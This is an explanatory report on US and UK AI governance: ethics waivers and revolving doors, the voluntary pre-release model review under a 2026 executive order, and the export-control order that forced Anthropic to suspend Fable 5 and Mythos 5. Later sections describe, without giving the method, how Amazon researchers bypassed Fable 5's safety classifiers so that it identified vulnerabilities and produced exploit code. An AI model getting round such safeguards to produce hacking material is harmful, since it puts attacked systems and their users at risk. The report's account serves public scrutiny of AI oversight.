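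Federal employees commit a crime if they take part in government matters that affect their own finances, unless the government grants a waiver. Sacks received two. One, dated March 5, 2025, covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry" (quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*). This meant he could work on rules for the whole crypto industry, rather than on a contract with one company he owned shares in. The other waiver covered AI. In June, Axios (2025) reported that a White House memo newly posted online indicated he was selling his holdings in companies such as xAI and Meta.

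Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, said he had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis and were meant to let him profit from his position. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in holdings at a cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. The Lever points out that Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the first waiver, which makes that approval less reassuring. The waivers prove that the White House knew about the conflict and allowed it, but they don't prove Clark's charge about motive or that Sacks shaped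 any policy to raise the value of his shares.

In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats asked Sacks how many days he had worked, because they suspected he had exceeded the 130-day limit (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation*, 2025). He left six months later and, according to Reuters, said he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee. An official told The Daily Signal that his days had not been consecutive. He could therefore have stayed within the limit, but the official's statement doesn't show how many days he worked.

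Sacks then became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, whose members include Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) classifies 12 of the 13 members as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant investments in AI. The project campaigns against corporate influence, counted only this council and set no threshold for "significant". Its figure describes who advises the president and can't be used to estimate how often people move between government and the labs.

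The other co-chair, Michael Kratsios, has moved between government and industry twice. He was acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering in Trump's first term, then became a managing director of Scale AI, which labels training data for language models, and returned to government in 2025 to run the White House science office (Davis Polk, 2025). Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI in June 2025. Senior full-time officials like Kratsios must file public financial reports, but they need only give the value of their trades in broad ranges, according to NOTUS's *An Army Under Secretary Purchased Stock in a Major Defense Contractor*, an article about an official with shares in SpaceX.

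### Former officials at the labs

General Paul Nakasone retired as NSA director in February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee that June. OpenAI (2024) said it chose him for his cybersecurity expertise. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, wrote that there was "only one reason" to appoint an NSA director and told people never to trust OpenAI's products, according to Roytburg (2024).

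OpenAI's appointment of Nakasone, a former NSA director, to its board is consistent with Snowden's suspicion, but also with a need for security expertise. A company that expects foreign spies to try to steal its models would want someone like Nakasone even if he never spoke to his old agency again. He had no authority over the NSA after he retired, and a board member's legal duty is to the company. US law also bars retired generals of his rank from lobbying the Pentagon for two years. Supporting Snowden's suspicion would require evidence of what Nakasone did on the board, for example that he pressed OpenAI to hand over user data.

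Britain publishes much more about such moves. Until October 2025, former ministers and the most senior officials had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) before taking a job, and the committee published its advice once the job was public. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Rishi Sunak covers a paid, part-time post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. As prime minister, Sunak had announced the creation of AISI, which now works with Anthropic on testing. He told the committee he would give his fees to a charity he founded with his wife.

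The committee found no sign that the job was a reward. Sunak had met Anthropic only at group events, and the government signed its cooperation agreement with the company in February 2025, after he left office. The Cabinet Office confirmed this, and its confirmation carries some weight because the rival party was in power by then. The committee told Sunak not to lobby the British government for Anthropic, initiate contact with the government on the company's behalf or advise on bids for government contracts. He could advise the company only on strategy, macroeconomics and geopolitics.

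Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street, took a full-time job in Anthropic's external affairs team. He had applied for an advertised post, whereas Anthropic approached Sunak. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Booth-Smith is slightly stricter than the one on Sunak, because it says he should not engage with the British government on Anthropic's behalf unless officials contact him first.

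Nearly all of these conditions ran for two years from the day each man left government in the summer of 2024, so they lapsed in the summer of 2026. The ban on using privileged information has no end date. Parliament separately forbids its members to lobby for pay, including Sunak, an MP, and Booth-Smith, a member of the House of Lords.

The rules stop applying two years after someone leaves office. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, was due to start in January 2026 as head of OpenAI for Countries, where he would lead the company's work with governments around the world (The Independent). The watchdog therefore had no conditions to set for him, although his is the only one of the three jobs that consists of dealing with governments.

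The government closed ACOBA on October 13, 2025. Critics had long called it "toothless", according to Civil Service World's *Acoba abolished as McFadden sets out plans for Ethics and Integrity Commission*. Former ministers now apply to the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards. The Civil Service Commission advises special advisers and officials from director general upwards, according to its *Advising on exits* (2025), while departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves. An AISI researcher who leaves for a lab would normally apply to their department, and no independent body would look at the individual case. In April 2026, the commission began its first audit of how departments treat these lower grades, according to Markson's *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules* (2026).

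### Lab researchers at the testing bodies

Both testing bodies hired from the labs early on. In 2024 the US Commerce Department made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at what is now CAISI. He had earlier run an OpenAI team that worked on making language models follow human intentions. Geoffrey Irving, who became AISI's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI.

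Economists call it capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery. A government tester who spent five years at a lab may share its view of which risks are serious, and may trust former colleagues' explanations when a result looks odd. A tester who hopes to work there next has a reason not to embarrass the lab, particularly if it pays several times a government salary. A tester who kept shares in the lab would lose money from a bad finding.

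Defenders of hiring from the labs argue that government testing bodies can find the expertise they need almost nowhere else. Few people have trained a frontier model or tried to break its safeguards with full access to it, and most of them learned to do so inside a handful of companies. A government that refused to hire them would get testers who were more independent but missed more problems. Former employees also know where a lab tends to cut corners, and some left because they disagreed with the lab.

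The reply is convincing about hiring but doesn't settle who should test what. A former OpenAI researcher can evaluate Google's models without much difficulty. US ethics rules already bar new federal employees for a year from specific matters involving a recent employer if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless their agency makes an exception. Shares are easier to deal with, since a testing body can require staff to sell them. The worry about staff's next jobs is the hardest to remove, because a ban long enough to work would also discourage good people from joining.

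Capture would also look different at a testing body than at a licensing agency, because a testing body has no permits to grant. The harm would be that testers friendly to the labs miss a danger or soften a report, which outsiders are unlikely to notice when the reports are unpublished.

### Evidence of influence

The dispute over contract terms adequately explains why the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. None of the seven Detachment 201 officers came from Anthropic, and OpenAI won a contract for classified systems, but these facts don't by themselves show that the reservists influenced the Pentagon's decisions.

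Better evidence would connect a person to a decision. Recusal records would show whether Weil stepped aside when OpenAI's business came up. Meeting logs would show who an adviser met and when, although ministerial registers and their equivalents rarely record what anyone said. At a testing body, it would be most useful to compare a draft report with the final one and see who asked for the changes.

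The White House changed one decision after a documented intervention. On May 21, 2026, it cancelled the first signing of the order on frontier-model review about three hours before the ceremony, when some company executives were already in the air. An official said Sacks had called Trump that morning "unbeknownst to anybody", according to Lawfare. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also spoken to the president since the previous night, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Unnamed people told Semafor that the three had persuaded the White House to drop the plan. Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed for the cancellation, PYMNTS reported.

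The sequence is good evidence that the calls mattered, but Trump may not have needed much persuading. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, and one of Axios' sources said that he "just hates regulation". The industry was also divided. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the voluntary review, so two labs lost the argument to the heads of two competitors. Sacks had left his adviser's post two months earlier, so a rule about special government employees would not have stopped him from calling.

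Trump signed an order on June 2. Comparing its text with the May 21 draft would show whether the callers won substantive changes or only a delay.

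## What do US rules say about government review before a release?

No federal statute requires a lab to let the government examine a model before releasing it. The rules come from presidential orders, which a president can sign without Congress and a successor can revoke on the first day in office, as happened to President Biden's 2023 order. President Trump's June 2026 order goes further than Biden's by covering access to the models themselves, but compliance is entirely voluntary.

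### The 2023 order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required companies to report to the government if they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about a fifth of the general threshold, so the requirement mostly applied to models that labs had not yet built.

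A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, its security measures, and who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that are enough to run a copy. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law. Biden relied on a power in it that lets the government demand information about industries that matter to national defence. This is more modest than the law's power to make a company supply a product, which Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. Officials could not use the information power to block a release, so a lab that filed a complete report could release its model the same day, whatever the report contained. The report did give officials a warning, and perhaps time to use some other power.

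In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

### Mythos and the change of policy

For the next fifteen months the administration resisted most proposals that might slow AI companies down. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws by itself and at scale. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted the change in policy.

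Press reports from that spring fit this account. In *Rewriting the rules of cyber defense*, Cilluffo cites a POLITICO report that technology companies were quietly meeting White House officials about Mythos, and a Wall Street Journal report that the administration was cautious about expanding access. On May 13, members of Congress asked the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, for a plan to handle the many software flaws that such models would uncover. In their letter, published by Representative Latta's office (2026), they also called for giving "trusted defenders" controlled access to the models. The June order contains versions of both ideas. However, Trump was due to sign an earlier draft only eight days after the letter, so the members were probably repeating proposals already in circulation.

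The order doesn't mention Mythos. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), refers only to new "cyber and national security considerations". The argument that Mythos prompted the order rests on the order's timing and narrow scope. The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, which fits a reaction to a model that can hack better than a general policy on dangerous AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same shift more broadly, from the "AI safety" of the 2023 order to "AI security".

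### From the May draft to the June order

In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR compared the signed order with the draft that Trump had pulled on May 21 and found two notable differences, both in the section on frontier models. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access to a model before other trusted partners received it, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The signed order also adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the drafting agencies must consult.

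So the opponents of the draft, or the industry more widely, got the window cut to a third of its length. They did not turn a compulsory scheme into a voluntary one, although some coverage gave that impression. *No Gate, Just Sharing*, a compliance briefing from Tech Jack Solutions, described the White House as revising the order "toward a voluntary model-sharing framework" after May 21. BGR would surely have listed a change of that size, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already indicated support for the May version as a voluntary review.

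### What Section 3 provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, to design the review within 60 days. They had to produce a benchmark and a framework.

The benchmark for cyber capabilities is classified. The NSA director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The text published in the Federal Register gives no number for the threshold and does not define "covered frontier model". It also does not specify who applies the threshold to a particular model. A developer may "engage the Federal Government" to find out, probably through the NSA, but the order does not name an office.

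Under Biden's 2023 order, a lab could tell from its own computing records whether it had crossed the threshold. Now it has to ask, and officials share their assessments "as appropriate". De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the government could publish a threshold and still keep its tests secret. Export-control rules have worked like that for decades, with published limits on encryption key length or processor speed. One weakness of the analogy is that the ability to break into a network is harder to specify than the length of a key. A lab that knew the exact test might also train its model to score just below the threshold. De Mooy's proposal partly meets this objection, since her public measure would only tell developers that a review was coming, and the assessment itself would use classified tests.

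The agencies may not be able to do the testing. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump.

The framework gives developers three options:

- They can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered one.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect their secrets and guard against insiders who might steal or misuse the model.
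- They can work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The order sets no penalty for developers that do none of this. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also warns that if they do take part, a federal system full of sensitive details about frontier models would attract attackers.

Section 3(c), the clause against mandatory licensing, is narrower than the White House described it. According to the fact sheet, "nothing shall be construed to authorize" such licensing, but the clause begins "Nothing in this section". It does not limit the powers that officials hold under other laws, and Section 5 expressly preserves those powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export-control law to cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, and Section 3(c) did not prevent this.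 A lab also could not sue to enforce the clause, because under Section 5 the order creates no right enforceable against the government.

### When the 30 days end

Many accounts get the timing wrong. Cameron (2026) wrote in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that the government would have up to 30 days to assess models "before they are released". Forlini (2026) specified in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that labs would submit them "prior to their public release".

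Under the order, the period runs for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service reads it the same way. The period is tied to public release only if a lab releases the model to the public and to trusted partners at the same time.

If a lab gives the NSA access to a model on March 1 and both sides use the full 30 days, the lab can give the model to a bank or an electricity company, for example, on March 31. The order does not specify when, or whether, the lab can launch the model publicly. Thirty days is also a maximum, so an afternoon of access would comply. A lab that launched a model ten days after government testing began would therefore not have breached the order.

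The order does not stop a lab from showing the model to an outside evaluator during the 30 days of government access. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from the nonprofit's later lawsuit seeking the framework, overstates the order by describing this period as "exclusive access" for the government before any other entity receives the model. The order never uses the word "exclusive". The framework that agencies wrote afterwards may be stricter on this point, but its text is secret.

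### The August framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the agencies had completed the framework by the August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The next day, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to the White House to review it. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but sources for Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said these companies had not seen details before the meeting. Both accounts can be true if the labs saw an early draft but not the final text.

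Details leaked within hours. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, people briefed on the meetings said a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework did not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who also said the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. The two outlets' sources may overlap, and most of their information probably came from the same briefing, so the leaks are better evidence of what officials told the companies than of the document's exact wording.

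Axios reported a leaked detail that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, when the models would sit in high-security environments with detailed access logs. It is unclear whose employees this means. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took it to mean the lab's own, which would seriously restrict a company that uses its unreleased models for research. But the order calls for insider-risk protection when the government gets access, so the limit may well apply to government staff.

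| Material | Status | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for cyber capabilities | Classified | Text of the order |
| Threshold for a covered model | Classified | Axios' account of the order |
| Text of the framework | Unpublished; an official implied in August that it was unclassified, but the government cited national security in October | The official's remark; an index of withheld records |
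| Names of the trusted partners | Unpublished | The same index |
| Closed models only | Leaked | People briefed on the August 4 meetings |
| No clear definition of "state of the art" | Leaked | The same people |
| Secure storage, access logs, limits on employees | Leaked | The same people |

The White House gave little reason for withholding the text of its AI framework. An official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A day later, three people said there was no plan to publish it, and the White House declined to comment, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

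There is a reasonable argument for withholding parts of such a document, because describing where the government stores a frontier model and who may access it would help someone planning to steal it. That argument doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model, which developers need in order to decide whether to volunteer.

### Complaints from smaller labs and Congress

Companies that missed the August 4 briefing had to decide whether to opt in without having read the terms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, although Nvidia, which champions open models, had staff there.

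Excluding open models could help or hurt the companies that make them. These companies avoid a review that their larger competitors face, but they told Nolan's newsletter that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though a voluntary scheme would probably not have reached them.

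Advocates on both sides of the regulation debate criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, objected that a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants fewer rules, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

On August 3, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to the administration about its policy on limiting access to advanced models. They asked for an unclassified account of the policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, the senators argued that a "black-box" process would push customers at home and abroad towards Chinese models, and that a proper review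 needs a statute. This argument is as much about commerce as civil liberties, which may make it more persuasive to an administration that often talks about beating China.

In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In October, two Democratic senators sent another letter, this time about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Republicans have said less about the framework, but after the June order, a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) raised a related concern about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. The White House does not have to answer any of these letters, and senators in the minority cannot issue subpoenas by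 themselves.

### The lawsuit over the text

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and on September 1 it sued them in Washington. In its complaint, the group cites the official's remark to Axios as evidence that the framework is not classified, and says it does not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Protect Democracy (2026) proposed a court order that would have required the agencies to hand over the records by September 30.

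The two sides instead reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record. On October 30 the government refused to release any of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirmed the refusal, and the fullest account is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small news site's summary of the government's letter and index. The index lists 30 records with 60 pages in total:

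- **The framework.** A seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The date supports the claim that the agencies met their deadline.
- **A draft executive order.** Seven pages dated May 24, three days after the cancelled signing, with discussion of legal authorities between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government offered this as its record of the legal authority for the framework.
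- **Messages about trusted partners.** Twenty-eight records, nearly all emails, in which officials told labs which partners had clearance for early access to a covered model. They run from June 25 to September 17.

The third group is the most revealing, even though the government withheld every page. It justified this by explaining that the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. Officials were therefore vetting labs' customers by name, and had begun more than five weeks before the framework was due. The government's index calls the models "covered", although in June the NSA director still had until August to set the threshold that defines the term. Either the NSA set the threshold early or officials used the term loosely.

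For the framework itself, the government relied partly on FOIA's national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified records. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have been careless, or parts of the document may be classified. The government may also have classified it later, since federal rules allow officials to classify a record after someone has requested it, under a senior official's direction. In its letter, the government warned of "grave damage to national security" from disclosure, yet the administration had gone through the framework with staff from several companies. Some of them may hold security clearances, but nobody has said that the August briefing required one.

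Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds when it published its account on November 6. By then, the administration's public announcements were about the September accord. Officials later met the six signatories and set dates for the accord's first steps, including the appointment of external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

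## Has the US government blocked or delayed a release?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to cut off access to two models three days after their launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back the general release of another model at the government's request. Several newsrooms have seen the Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic, so there is good evidence of what the government ordered. Its reasons are harder to establish because most accounts of them come from unnamed people with a stake in the matter.

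### The launch and Amazon's warning

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The two are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers screen for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, so Anthropic limited it to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. Anthropic said at launch that it was deploying Mythos 5 "in collaboration with the US government".

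Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the launch several times and nobody had objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the US government and AISI were among those who had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites unnamed sources who said the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the June 2 executive order. That would be an odd choice, because the agencies had until August to write the framework.

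By Thursday, June 11, Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding that day on a call with White House officials about something else, according to two people familiar with Amazon cited in *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models.

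Politico's source said instead that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Whether Amazon volunteered the information matters because it is a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

The number of companies that raised concerns is also uncertain. Axios reported that at least five others called officials, while Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found the workaround. Neither outlet named the other companies, and Anthropic has publicly described only Amazon's report.

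### Friday, June 12

The timeline for the day combines Axios' reporting, the Politico account that Hindustan Times relays, and Anthropic's statement.

| Time (Eastern) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early Friday | Officials begin hours of talks to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | Unnamed official |
| About noon | Officials first contact Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Unnamed person close to Anthropic |
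| 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Unnamed Anthropic source |
| About 1:15 p.m. | Amodei joins the talks | Unnamed person close to Anthropic |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order | Anthropic's public statement; Bloomberg saw the letter |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Press report; Anthropic confirmed the shutdown |

The government first made an informal request with a 90-minute deadline. The deadline passed at 2:30 p.m., and nearly three hours later Anthropic still had not withdrawn the models. The two sides disagree about what Anthropic refused to do.

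David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's version under his own name the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly". As a former adviser, he may have heard this second-hand. IAPP reports that a senior White House official told Politico the administration had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

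Amodei almost certainly refused to withdraw the model, since Anthropic argued publicly that evening that a narrow jailbreak (a way to bypass a model's safeguards) did not justify a recall. It is less clear that he refused to repair it. Anthropic spent part of the next two weeks training a better classifier, which it could hardly have done in 90 minutes, so the demand to fix or remove the model by 2:30 p.m. was in practice a demand to remove it.

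The order was an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times published Bloomberg's report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

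US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5, but officials had spent the day asking for a complete withdrawal.

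### The two legal grounds

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the letter's legal basis. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations allows the department to impose controls through a private "is-informed" letter if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

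Applying these rules to a chatbot was new. Fable 5's customers send requests and get answers over the internet, while the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the department still had them on its website when Lutnick sent the letter.

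Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access. Congress would have little reason to pass it if the department already had that power. But the bill isn't conclusive evidence that Commerce lacks the power, since legislators sometimes write a disputed power into law to settle the dispute.

It was also difficult to call the model itself a controlled technology, because the statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and the letter did not identify the item. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule had covered model weights but not models, and the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce even that rule.

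The letter was also unusually broad. Section 744.22 concerns specific countries, but Lutnick's letter applied to every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds. Just Security also considered the order's breadth unprecedented.

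In a June 18 letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process that Section 4817 requires before the department identifies a technology for control. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had judged them all by the same standard, and who would decide when access could resume (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

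### The customer's lawsuit

Five days later, on June 23, an Anthropic customer sued the federal government in Washington, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The customer, Legion LegalTech, is a US company that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, that the model was integral to its platform, and that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026).

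The act exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a challenger's strongest argument is the one Legion made, that the department acted entirely outside its authority under the act.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, leaving the judge little to vacate. Courts usually dismiss a case as moot once the disputed rule is gone, but they sometimes continue if the defendant stopped voluntarily and could start again. Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose the order. The outcome of *Legion LegalTech v. United States* is unclear. Without a ruling on the merits, Commerce's theory that using a model remotely can be an export remains untested, and the department can rely on it again.

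### How serious was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Both sides agree that this happened but disagree about whether it put anyone in danger.

Anthropic gave its most detailed defence in *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on June 30, 2026. It tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argued that the bypass affected only that margin.

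Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research report. She knows the field well, but Anthropic had shown her the report, so she was not chosen at random. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers also objected that the ban was hampering defensive work.

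Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround had opened up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence of what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, but weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could have gotten with the same bypass, because the model behind Fable's classifiers was much stronger than the models in the comparison. The government may have been worried about that larger risk, but it has not published a test in which anyone reached Mythos-level capabilities through the bypass. Anthropic says its own review found no such case.

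Anthropic's account also changed a little. On June 12 the company mentioned only the identification of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and it did not mention the exploit code until June 30. By then it had spent over two weeks reviewing the report with the government, so it may have known more.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the original safeguards, whose weakness had apparently led the department to act. CAISI has not published its findings, so outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account against them.

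There may have been other reasons for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* described fears that China could obtain and copy the model. Semafor later wrote in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) that the US was concerned about partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

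A worry about China would explain why the order was aimed at foreigners. A nationality rule is a poor defence against a jailbreak, since an American criminal can use one too. But export law may have been the quickest tool available, and Lutnick would have had to cite a foreign risk to use it. The feud over Anthropic's Pentagon contract probably contributed too. Nolan reports that it had deepened animosity towards the company among Trump's technology officials, which might explain why they had so little patience on June 12. Amazon's report explains why the order came that day.

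### The exemption and the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and talks continued daily. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign staff. Semafor, which broke the story, reported that the list included more than 100 institutions, among them major companies and government agencies.

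Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) and the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quote the same letter, so its wording is well established although the department did not publish it. A Commerce spokesman, Benno Kass, defended the decision on the record. For those four days, Lutnick, a cabinet secretary, decided by name which organisations could use Mythos 5, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

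Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models in a third letter on June 30, eighteen days after imposing it. In the letter, which Reuters saw, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*).

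Anthropic described its promises the same day in more detail and with more limits. It said it would give designated government partners early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards. It would also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, contribute staff and computing power to joint research, and help develop a shared voluntary standard for the industry. None of these commitments requires Anthropic to wait for the government's answer before launching a model.

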